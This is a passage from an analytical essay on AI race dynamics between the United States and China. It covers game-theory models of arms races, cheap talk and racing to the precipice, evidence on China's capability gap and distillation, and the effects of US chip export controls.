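| 0.10 | 9% | −0.45 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.15 | 13% | −0.54 | 60% | 16% |

In the first row, 95% of types would hold back if they were sure their rival would too, yet the chance that both hold back is less than half. These figures are illustrative and do not measure any real government.

The share of types that race simplifies to u/(0.1 + u), which is the number of unconditional racers divided by the total number of unconditional racers and restrainers. The types in between follow whichever group is larger. If the range ran from −0.85 to 0.1 instead, there would be no unconditional restrainers to start a chain of trust, and every type would race. If the range ended at or below 0, there would be no unconditional racers, and every type would hold back.

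This example has only one equilibrium because the range of types is wider than d − c. More generally, Baliga and Sjöström show that there is a single equilibrium if the two states' types are independent and the probability density of types is below 1/(d − c) everywhere. The limit on density keeps the slope of each state's response below 1, the same threshold that separates stable from runaway responses in the linear example. With a narrower range, such as −0.8 to −0.1, no type would race or show restraint regardless of what it expects the other state to do. Universal racing and universal restraint are then both equilibria, and the outcome depends on which one the two governments expect.

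A reputation for hostility on one side makes both states more likely to race. If one state's range of hostility in the example shifts up by 0.05 and the other's stays the same, the chance of racing rises from 50% to 64% for the first and to 61% for the second. The second state also starts racing at a slightly lower level of hostility than the first, because it faces the more threatening opponent. An observer who compared their behaviour could easily misjudge which state had the more aggressive aims.

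The two states' types may also be correlated. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of a dispute over an oil field of uncertain size, where a state that thinks the field is valuable will suspect that its rival thinks so too. Superintelligence may be a similar prize. The more decisive a government thinks superintelligence would be, the more reason it has to expect a race. The overall effect on the two chains is ambiguous.

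### What talk can change

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, studied a harsher case, in which every type prefers to race if its rival does. No type restrains itself unconditionally, so nothing starts a chain of trust. An arms race is certain, however few unconditional racers there are, if the distribution of types meets what they call the multiplier condition, which holds when each type would race if it expected all the types more inclined to race than itself to do so. An even spread of types satisfies this condition. It fails if the types most inclined to race are rare enough, because the chance of facing one is then too small to make the next type race.

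The race also depends on each state being unsure of the other's preferences. If both knew one state's preferences and that state was not too inclined to race, there would be an equilibrium in which it held back, and so did every type of rival except those that would race whatever it did.

Baliga and Sjöström then let the two governments exchange messages before they choose. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they are non-binding and have no direct effect on either side's payoff. It is not obvious that they could help, because every type, including the most aggressive, wants its rival to hold back and so seems to have a reason to sound peaceful. If the tougher types said "Hawk" and the rest said "Dove", a race would still be certain.

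The arrangement that works is stranger. The toughest and the most peaceful types both say "Dove", and only a group in between says "Hawk".

| Type | Message | If the rival says "Dove" | If the rival says "Hawk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Dove | Races | Races |
| Fairly tough | Hawk | Races | Holds back |
| Normal | Dove | Holds back | Races |

Very tough types intend to race anyway, so they choose the message most likely to keep the rival unarmed. Fairly tough types care most about matching their rival, and they say "Hawk" because they then know exactly what will happen next. Normal types say "Dove" because saying "Hawk" would draw them into more races.

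After two "Dove" messages, a normal type knows that its rival is either normal or very tough. The fairly tough types have already identified themselves, so they no longer spread fear of the very tough types to the normal majority. If very tough types are rare enough, a normal type accepts the risk and holds back. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the probability of a race can fall from one to almost zero if unconditional racers are rare enough.

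The requirement that unconditional racers be "sufficiently rare" is demanding. Suppose that each state's cost of racing is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, that holding back against a racer costs 2, and that racing alone brings a gain of 0.01. Then 1% of types race whatever the other state does. Without talk, both states always race. With talk, about 7% of types are very tough and 11% fairly tough in the model's solution, and both states hold back 68% of the time. In about 12% of cases, a very tough state deceives a normal one and races alone. The equations for this arrangement have no solution once the share of unconditional racers exceeds about 3.7%.

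Talk does not guarantee this result even below that level, because there is always another equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages. Talk also cannot help in a prisoner's dilemma, where both states race regardless of what they hear.

Baliga and Sjöström match their three groups to historical cases. Britain proposed a "naval holiday" to Germany before the First World War and was ready to build if Germany refused, as a normal type would. Hitler signed a naval agreement in 1935 that he did not intend to keep. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. The cases illustrate the groups but do not test the model, since anyone can assign a leader to a group once the outcome is known. They do show why harsh language is a poor guide to aims, and in the model the unconditional racers sound peaceful.

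### How an outsider can set off a race

Public statements can also make a race more likely. Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012) adds a hawkish extremist in one country who knows how inclined its government is to race and wants it to race. He can only make public statements, and everyone knows what he wants.

The extremist makes a provocative statement only when his home government is a weak moderate, which races only if it thinks its rival is very likely to race. The rival infers from the statement that the home government is about to race, so it races too, unless it is the type that always holds back. The home government foresees this and races. The statement has this effect even if neither government trusts the extremist or shares his aims.

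His silence also does damage, because the rival infers from it that the home government is not a weak moderate and so rules out some of the types that would have held back. In the earlier example with u = 0.1, each state races half the time if there is no extremist. With an extremist, the home government always races after a provocation, and its rival races 91% of the time. After silence, the home government still races 81% of the time and its rival 75%. Every type of both governments would be better off without the extremist, including the types that agree with him. The damage from silence is smaller if the rival suspects that the extremist may be uninformed.

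This strategy fails for a hawkish extremist if racing is a strategic substitute, because making the rival more likely to race would push his own government to back down, which he doesn't want. Only a dovish extremist has influence in that case. When racing is a strategic complement, a dovish extremist has no influence because he would always send the calming message, so it would reveal nothing.

The language of an "AI race" seems to be an example of mistrust turning into escalation. *Against racing to AGI* lists several American cases. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. OpenAI also argued that some regulation, such as limits on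 the use of copyrighted material, would hurt the United States in a race with China.

The model only partly fits companies that mention China in disputes over regulation. A provocation works in the model because the extremist makes it selectively, so a company that mentions China in every dispute tells Beijing nothing about whether the White House is wavering. The US government has also used this language, in an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. The model of cheap talk applies instead when a government speaks for itself.

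Race language may do more harm through domestic politics. Baliga and Sjöström consider a leader who becomes more popular by responding aggressively to a provocation. If that gain in popularity is larger than d − c, and the types are suitably distributed, the two governments can no longer agree to ignore the provocation, because an aggressive response is the only equilibrium. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes a similar pressure in *Beyond the AI Race*, arguing that talk of a race makes it politically difficult to propose cooperation without seeming to concede an advantage, and encourages officials to see precautions as offensive moves. This is an expert's judgement, and Xiao offers no measurements to support it.

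### What each side thinks the other wants

How much of this applies to the United States and China depends partly on whether China is trying to build superintelligence or mainly wants to use AI throughout its economy. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants who knew China's AI research communities reported widespread scepticism that an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in capability as AI systems improve their successors) would happen. A professor from China said that Chinese AI companies are "very application oriented" and "just want to use AI to make some money".

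Several European participants reported similar scepticism and contrasted it with the mindset of Silicon Valley, so Silicon Valley's may be the unusual view. But the interviewers did not choose their participants at random, and they call their international comparisons speculative. The remarks are also about researchers and companies, and political leaders could have other plans or adopt them later.

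Xiao argues that Americans have misread China's goal and that "race" also misdescribes AI development itself, because supply chains, researchers and open-source software still cross borders. Xiao also warns that AI failures can be hard to distinguish from deliberate acts. A government that already believes it is in a hostile race is more likely to treat a malfunction as an attack, and AI systems act so fast that officials may have little time to check.

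Western observers have also misjudged China's progress. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites evidence that they have historically overestimated it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to match American ones at a much lower cost, commentators called it a "Sputnik moment" and US technology shares fell sharply. Later analysis suggested that simply extrapolating existing trends could have predicted the model's performance, and the accuracy of the reported training cost remains disputed. The same paper recommends that a government AGI project track its rival's data centres through their energy use. That would improve estimates of China's capacity but reveal little about its aims, since the same data centre can serve factories and shops or train a system meant to surpass human researchers.

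The strongest argument that the race story is accurate holds even if China is not aiming at superintelligence today, because Aschenbrenner's claim is about what any government will do once it takes the technology seriously. The professor in the interview study said that people in China think an intelligence explosion is "years ahead", but that view of the timing could change quickly after a breakthrough. China could then redirect its commercial chips, engineers and data centres to a sprint. Jervis's point that no government can bind its successors also supports this argument, as does the cheap-talk model, in which the most determined racers are among those who sound peaceful. In a detailed scenario of AGI development, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues also predict a race between the two countries, though they do not endorse one.

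This argument is a better reason to prepare for a Chinese sprint than to assume that one is under way. The difference matters because American behaviour affects how likely a sprint is. If Chinese leaders share the scepticism reported in the interviews, they see little to gain from reaching superintelligence first and little to lose from reaching it second, so h and d are both low. If d is below c, an American race gives them no additional reason to race. American officials and executives who insist that the winner will dominate the world give those leaders a reason to raise their estimates of h and d.

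## How a lead or a lag changes each side's response

In most of the games so far, the two states were equally likely to reach advanced AI first. In practice the United States is ahead, and a state with a lead to protect faces a different choice from one that has to catch up.

### How much caution a lead allows

Formal work on this question starts with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity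 between teams and e = 1 means a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore stays out as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, and the leader chooses exactly that:

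s = Δ/e

If the lead, Δ, is larger than the enmity, e, the leader chooses total safety. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles its safety level and cuts the risk to 40%. With no lead, it takes no precautions and disaster is certain. The follower never overtakes the leader in this model, but the leader takes fewer precautions because of the threat that it might.

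Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that information raises the risk of disaster. For two teams with e = 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the risk is 42% if the teams know each other's capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and zero if they know neither. Teams that know they are closely matched have the most reason to take risks. Intelligence about a rival's data centres could therefore make a close race more dangerous, although they add that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. More competitors usually raise the risk too. When teams know each other's capabilities, it rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five.

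### When the follower blocks restraint

In this model, at full enmity (e = 1), a disaster is no worse than losing to a rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Edward Roussel and colleagues, allows a disaster to be much worse than any defeat and gives each side only two options, racing or holding back. It has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

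Four quantities drive the results:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's relative advantage in such things as computing power and research progress.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 to a state, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states. It is measured against a safe win, so C = 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as winning is good.
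- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how loosely the result follows from capability. The preprint describes it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but one state always wins in the equations, so σ works more like luck.

The preprint assumes that a winner that has raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. It bases this figure on expert surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. The surveys are a reason to take the risk seriously, but they are not evidence for 15% in particular. The same number also determines how much speed a racer gains, so it affects the results in two ways.

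When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A state that races alone multiplies its odds of winning by g = exp(0.15/σ), which is about 4.5 when σ is 0.1. Let P be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. It should hold back against a restrained rival if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − 1/g)(1 − P) − 1

and against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(g − 1)(1 − P) − 1

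Both thresholds fall as P rises. The leader gains less from haste because it will probably win anyway, so it holds back at a lower level of harm from a catastrophe (C) than the follower does. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give these ranges of C for each stable outcome.

| Gap Δ | Leader's chance if both choose alike | Only joint racing | Joint racing or joint restraint | Leader holds back, follower races | Only joint restraint |
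|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

With a gap of 0.1 and C = 2, the leader would hold back if the follower did, but the follower races whatever the leader does, so the leader races too. With a gap of 0.2 and the same C, the leader holds back and the follower races, an outcome the preprint calls "subversion". Neither would change its choice if the other did, so complementarity has no effect on behaviour in this case, and promises of reciprocity would achieve nothing.

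The thresholds are sensitive to the assumptions. At parity, doubling σ lowers the first from 1.6 to 0.8 and the second from 8.9 to 2.2, because speed helps less when luck matters more. Reducing W to 0.7 instead lowers them to 0.8 and 5.9. If racing carried a 5% risk of losing control rather than 15%, and a correspondingly smaller gain in speed, joint restraint at parity would require C to be at least 2.9.

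Joint restraint in this model also differs somewhat from the moratorium that the preprint advocates. As in RAND's model, one state still wins the race when both hold back, though here with no risk of losing control. The equations are therefore of little use for analysing a complete halt.

The preprint argues that the perceived value of C is rising, and cites open letters by researchers, a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, and the creation of government safety institutes since 2023. This evidence shows that concern has grown, but not what value of C either government acts on, because a government can fund a safety institute and still think that losing the race would be worse.

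### Whether a close race favours a truce

Armstrong and colleagues consider parity the most dangerous position. According to the preprint, the temptation to cut corners likewise peaks when two states are evenly matched. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, recommends that democracies secure a commanding lead by 2028, partly to avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck" contest.

Goldstein and Salib (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might reasonably run if the opponent has ten miles to go. Two runners at the starting line would do better to cancel the race.

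The favourite has more reason to cancel a race when the race is close. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth −5 and cancelling is worth 0. A side with a 95% chance of winning has an expected value of 0.7 from racing, while a side with an even chance has an expected value of −2. The favourite will agree to cancel only if its chance of winning is below about 83%.

Goldstein and Salib's argument depends on both sides being able to call off the race together. They accept that if winning and losing are the only options, each should "run like mad". In the other two models, each side chooses alone and promises aren't binding, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could move teams away from the dangerous equilibrium. The two camps therefore disagree more about whether a truce could be enforced than about the effect of a close race.

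The two papers also differ on how much a small lead is worth. Armstrong and colleagues give the whole prize to whoever finishes first, by any margin. Goldstein and Salib think AI may have "momentum", so that a 5% advantage brings a modest gain and a 10% advantage brings far more than twice as much. Two nearly tied states would then gain little from slightly more effort, especially since each can match the other's investment. That reasoning holds only if a state notices its rival's lead in time to match it. If early leads compound quickly, a tied state has good reason to fear even a small one. The reasoning also fails if, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, any lead at the finish wins the whole prize.

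The table above supports both sides of the dispute. At exact parity, joint restraint can hold at a lower C than at either larger gap, but joint racing can also persist up to a much higher C. The preprint's text describes racing as the unique stable outcome as dominant near parity, but its formulas make the range of C where racing is the only stable outcome widest at a moderate gap of about 0.13, where it reaches 3.1. Closeness mainly widens the range in which each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At parity, a state that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back should hold back once C exceeds about 2.9.

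The models also differ on who would refuse a deal. In the footrace, a clear leader refuses because cancelling means giving up a prize it will probably win. In the preprint, the follower refuses because the leader would probably win a slower race. It would therefore be hard to persuade Washington to share advanced AI equally, or Beijing to accept an agreement that froze the current ranking.

### What the follower gains from the leader's work

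A state that comes second can still benefit from the winner's discoveries. In RAND's model, this raises B, the value of second place, and so lowers the reward for racing, R = (0.5 − x)(A − B). With A = 10, x = 0.3 and a shared cost K of 1, raising B from 2 to 6 cuts R from 1.6 to 0.8. Racing against a restrained rival then brings a loss of 0.2 instead of a gain of 0.6, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. A state still has to be 80% sure of its rival's restraint before it holds back. For restraint to be the better choice at even odds, B would have to exceed 7.5.

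In the preprint's model, the same change cuts W from 0.8 to 0.4. When neither side leads and σ is 0.1, this lowers the minimum C at which joint restraint holds from 1.1 to almost zero.

Ideas spread when researchers gossip, change jobs, or reconstruct results from public information, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* from Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Just knowing that something is possible can also persuade others to work on it.

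Open-weight models (those whose trained parameters are published) spread capability more directly, and most of China's leading AI companies release their best models this way, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The leader therefore also benefits from the follower's work. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, written from an investor's point of view, notes that a Western company may lawfully train on a Chinese open model, while OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit equivalent use of their models' outputs.

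Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, is the most disputed channel. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In a commentary on the American government memo that followed, Fudan University (2026) argued that the memo was meant to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, aligned with American interests. Several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress.

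ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tries to estimate the total benefit, which it calls "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. ChinaTalk relies on an estimate by the think tank IFP that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. It suspects that the full benefit is larger, since followers can also buy last year's training data cheaply, hear about new techniques and steal secrets. There is little direct evidence for IFP's estimate, though, and it would be too high if Chinese companies simply use their computing power more efficiently.

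Some specialists think distillation matters less. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges the effect of the operations Anthropic described to be very mixed. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes from experience at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils. He argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a cheap start, and that the large gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. Chinese experts could write the starting data instead, at greater cost and trouble. If he is right, blocking distillation would make catching up more expensive but would not prevent it.

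Copying also weakens the leader's reason to invest. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth of that going to the final training runs of the models it released. Much of the rest went to finding out what works, and a follower can skip some of that work by copying the results. Each extra dollar the leader spends therefore gives it a smaller advantage than it would if its rival couldn't copy.

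A leader that loses ground this way also becomes less willing to share. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and screen for attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence points to a 90–99% drop in the data distillers obtain, though it expects them to find ways around the safeguards. Users can also still see a coding model's actions. To the extent that these measures work, they bring B back down and can turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint that depends on spillovers is therefore unreliable, because the more spillovers help the follower, the more reason the leader has to cut them off.

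They may also matter least when the stakes are highest. If a few months' lead were enough to disable a rival's weapons, a copy that arrived afterwards would be worth little.

### How far behind China is

On Epoch AI's index of general capability, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI later found that the best open-weight models, recently led by Chinese models, had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI puts the frontier's average pace at 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. The four-month figure measures how long ago closed models reached the same score, and it is smaller when the frontier has recently jumped.

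In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a similar narrowing, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber capabilities.

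The gap may since have started to widen. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the gap could grow to as much as nine months as the United States restricts Chinese companies' access to rented chips and American companies protect their models from distillation. This figure is a trade-press projection, not a new measurement.

Other measures make the gap look negligible. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called it "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). In October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% and called that the lowest on record. These figures are compatible with estimates of the gap in months, because a few percent on a test can represent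 many months of work.

Public tests probably make Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* cites an analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Release dates also understate the American lead, since Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months. A personal estimate published in ChinaTalk adds about two months for this.

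Together, these figures support a lead of between four months and a year, but they do not show how much caution such a lead allows. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that depends on how the lead compares with the time a follower could save by dropping all precautions. A seven-month lead allows the leader total safety if the follower would save three months, but only half that level of safety, at e = 1, if the follower would save 14 months. Nobody has measured which saving is closer to the truth.

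The gap between countries may also matter less than the gap between companies. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, OpenAI's best model was about 8 points ahead of the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, but less than 3 points ahead of Google's, a difference well within the margin of error. If companies set their own safety levels, the pressure on OpenAI to cut corners came mainly from other US companies.

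Governments respond to the gap they perceive. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead is always better. Qian argues that many of them also treat China's electricity supply or its number of engineers as signs that it is about to catch up, although neither makes up for its shortage of advanced chips. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped a coding leaderboard in 2026, the White House adviser David Sacks took it as evidence that the United States should not slow AI with excessive regulation. Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict this response to a closer race, whereas Goldstein and Salib recommend responding with a truce.

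## Chip export controls and China's drive for self-reliance

The United States tries to keep its lead in AI mainly by limiting China's access to advanced chips. Of the AI policies in dispute between the two countries, this one shows most clearly how one government's action changes the other's incentives.

Chip export controls reduce the computing power China can buy now. They also make Chinese chip-making more profitable, because customers who can't get American chips have to buy domestic ones. The loss of computing power can slow China down while the higher profits speed up its investment, so the net effect depends on how many years ahead one looks. The controls may also make Beijing less willing to cooperate on AI safety.

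### The controls and China's answers

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment needed to make them. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, designed slightly weaker chips for its Chinese customers, and new rules in October 2023 covered those too. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, described the aim as limiting China's ability to buy and make advanced chips for military advantage.

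In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips rely on (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, which names foreign bodies that exporters generally need a licence to supply (Kelley Drye, *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*, 2024). China responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, three metals used in electronics and weapons.

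The Trump administration has since both loosened and tightened chip controls. In May 2025 it said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan from the last days of the Biden administration to license chip exports worldwide. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that the administration also warned companies that using AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei risked breaking US export law. It blocked the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

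The H200, a much stronger chip, followed a similar course. Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and BIS began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that sales to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and that a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) kept a presumption of denial for chips re-exported from other countries. The H200s, which are made in Taiwan, therefore went through the United States, where importers paid a 25% tariff.

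Chinese companies could also get round the controls by renting chips abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* of January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a top customer of several American cloud companies. He added that Malaysia had built about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, roughly Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024, and that much of it served Chinese companies.

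BIS released a rule on 16 November 2026 to close this route. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China or another restricted country. The unit combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations, and the threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States.

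The rule took effect on 19 November, but it allows exceptions. BIS will consider licence applications case by case, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* adds that the rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what shoppers and social media users see.

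China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), but did not say what they would be.

Not every American step was a response to China. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed BIS to issue it. Members of Congress had criticized the Commerce Department for doing too little. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the best-known opponent of the controls, had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, the Chinese academic Chen Hong attributed the rule to domestic pressure and struggles between departments. If he is right, much of this step belongs in b1, the domestic term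 of the linear example, although Beijing has to respond to it either way.

### What China can buy now

Chinese companies want more computing power than they can get. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that by the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times its price a year earlier. A server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States still bars from China, cost more than 20 million yuan.

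Washington and Beijing both contributed to the scarcity these prices show. About 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. The Hong Kong stock has about 800 times the computing power at which the November rule requires a licence for a foreign data centre.

Sales of the H200 have therefore been small. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* puts that at about 2% of the company's revenue. Nvidia has not said how much of the $2.4 billion came from the H200. In November it stopped these shipments without giving a reason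 or saying whether the halt was permanent.

Renting abroad was probably a much larger source. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is between four and seven times annual licensed Hopper sales at the October quarter's rate. The forecast is a rough guide to China's loss because it may include sales to other customers in the five countries and because Nvidia says it can sell the chips elsewhere.

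Chinese companies can also still buy weaker American products. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the controls and have a combined list price of more than $35 billion. The controls have made computing power more expensive and less convenient for Chinese companies, but have not cut them off from it.

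### What controls do for Chinese chip-makers

A new chip-maker needs customers who will put up with its early products. Before 2022, a Chinese AI company had little reason to choose a Huawei chip over a better one from Nvidia that came with familiar software. By keeping Nvidia out of China, the United States gave Huawei customers that Chinese subsidies alone had struggled to win. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made this argument for years, though his company stood to lose sales from the controls.

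American export controls and Chinese chip investment are strategic complements, because the more chips Washington withholds, the more Beijing gains from building its own supply. China is buying fewer chips because it can't buy more, so the drop doesn't show whether it has become less keen to compete.

Suppose controls deprive China of 60 units of computing power a year, and the extra investment they provoke yields 20 units in the first year, 40 in the second, and so on.

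| Year | Lost imports | Extra domestic output | Net effect that year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −60 | +20 | −40 | −40 |
| 2 | −60 | +40 | −20 | −60 |
| 3 | −60 | +60 | 0 | −60 |
| 4 | −60 | +80 | +20 | −40 |
| 5 | −60 | +100 | +40 | 0 |

From the fourth year, China gains more computing power each year than it would have without the controls, though it doesn't make up its total loss until the fifth. Controls therefore look effective to someone who expects the decisive advances in AI within two or three years, and counterproductive to someone who expects them in ten. The numbers are invented, and the crossover disappears if the chips China is missing improve enough each year to increase the loss by 20 units annually. China then stays 40 units behind every year, even as its own industry grows.

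The outcome then depends on how quickly Chinese production is growing, which is hard to establish. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. The first figure is an estimate by an official defending the controls, and the second is a plan. Even if Huawei met its plan, it would have made only about as many chips in the year as Beijing was holding up in Hong Kong, and the H200 has capabilities that Chinese chips have yet to match.

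Controls on equipment and memory work against this second effect, because a chip-maker with plenty of customers but no access to the best machines can't expand as quickly as it wants. The United States can therefore sell China chips but withhold the tools to make them, which keeps China dependent, or withhold both, which does more damage now but leaves Chinese makers with a captive market. It did the first with the H200 and has moved towards the second since November. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, according to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Head Topics' compilation of Singaporean news reports.

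### Evidence from firms

Han, Jiang and Mei, in *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling* (2024), measured how closely the two countries' technologies are connected in each field by how often patents in one country cite patents from the other. They compared the results with the performance of Chinese firms over the first two decades of the century. As a field became more separate, Chinese firms in it took out more patents but became less productive and less valuable. This is roughly what one would expect if separation makes companies redo work they could once have borrowed. However, the result is a correlation, the study period ends before the main chip controls began, and a patent count is weak evidence of whether a company can make a competitive chip.

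In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues studied how export controls affected American suppliers. They compared suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to the controls with similar firms. The affected suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not cover. Their shares lost about 2.5% relative to the comparison firms, or some $130 billion in total, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell. The researchers found no sign that the suppliers replaced the lost business at home or in friendly countries.

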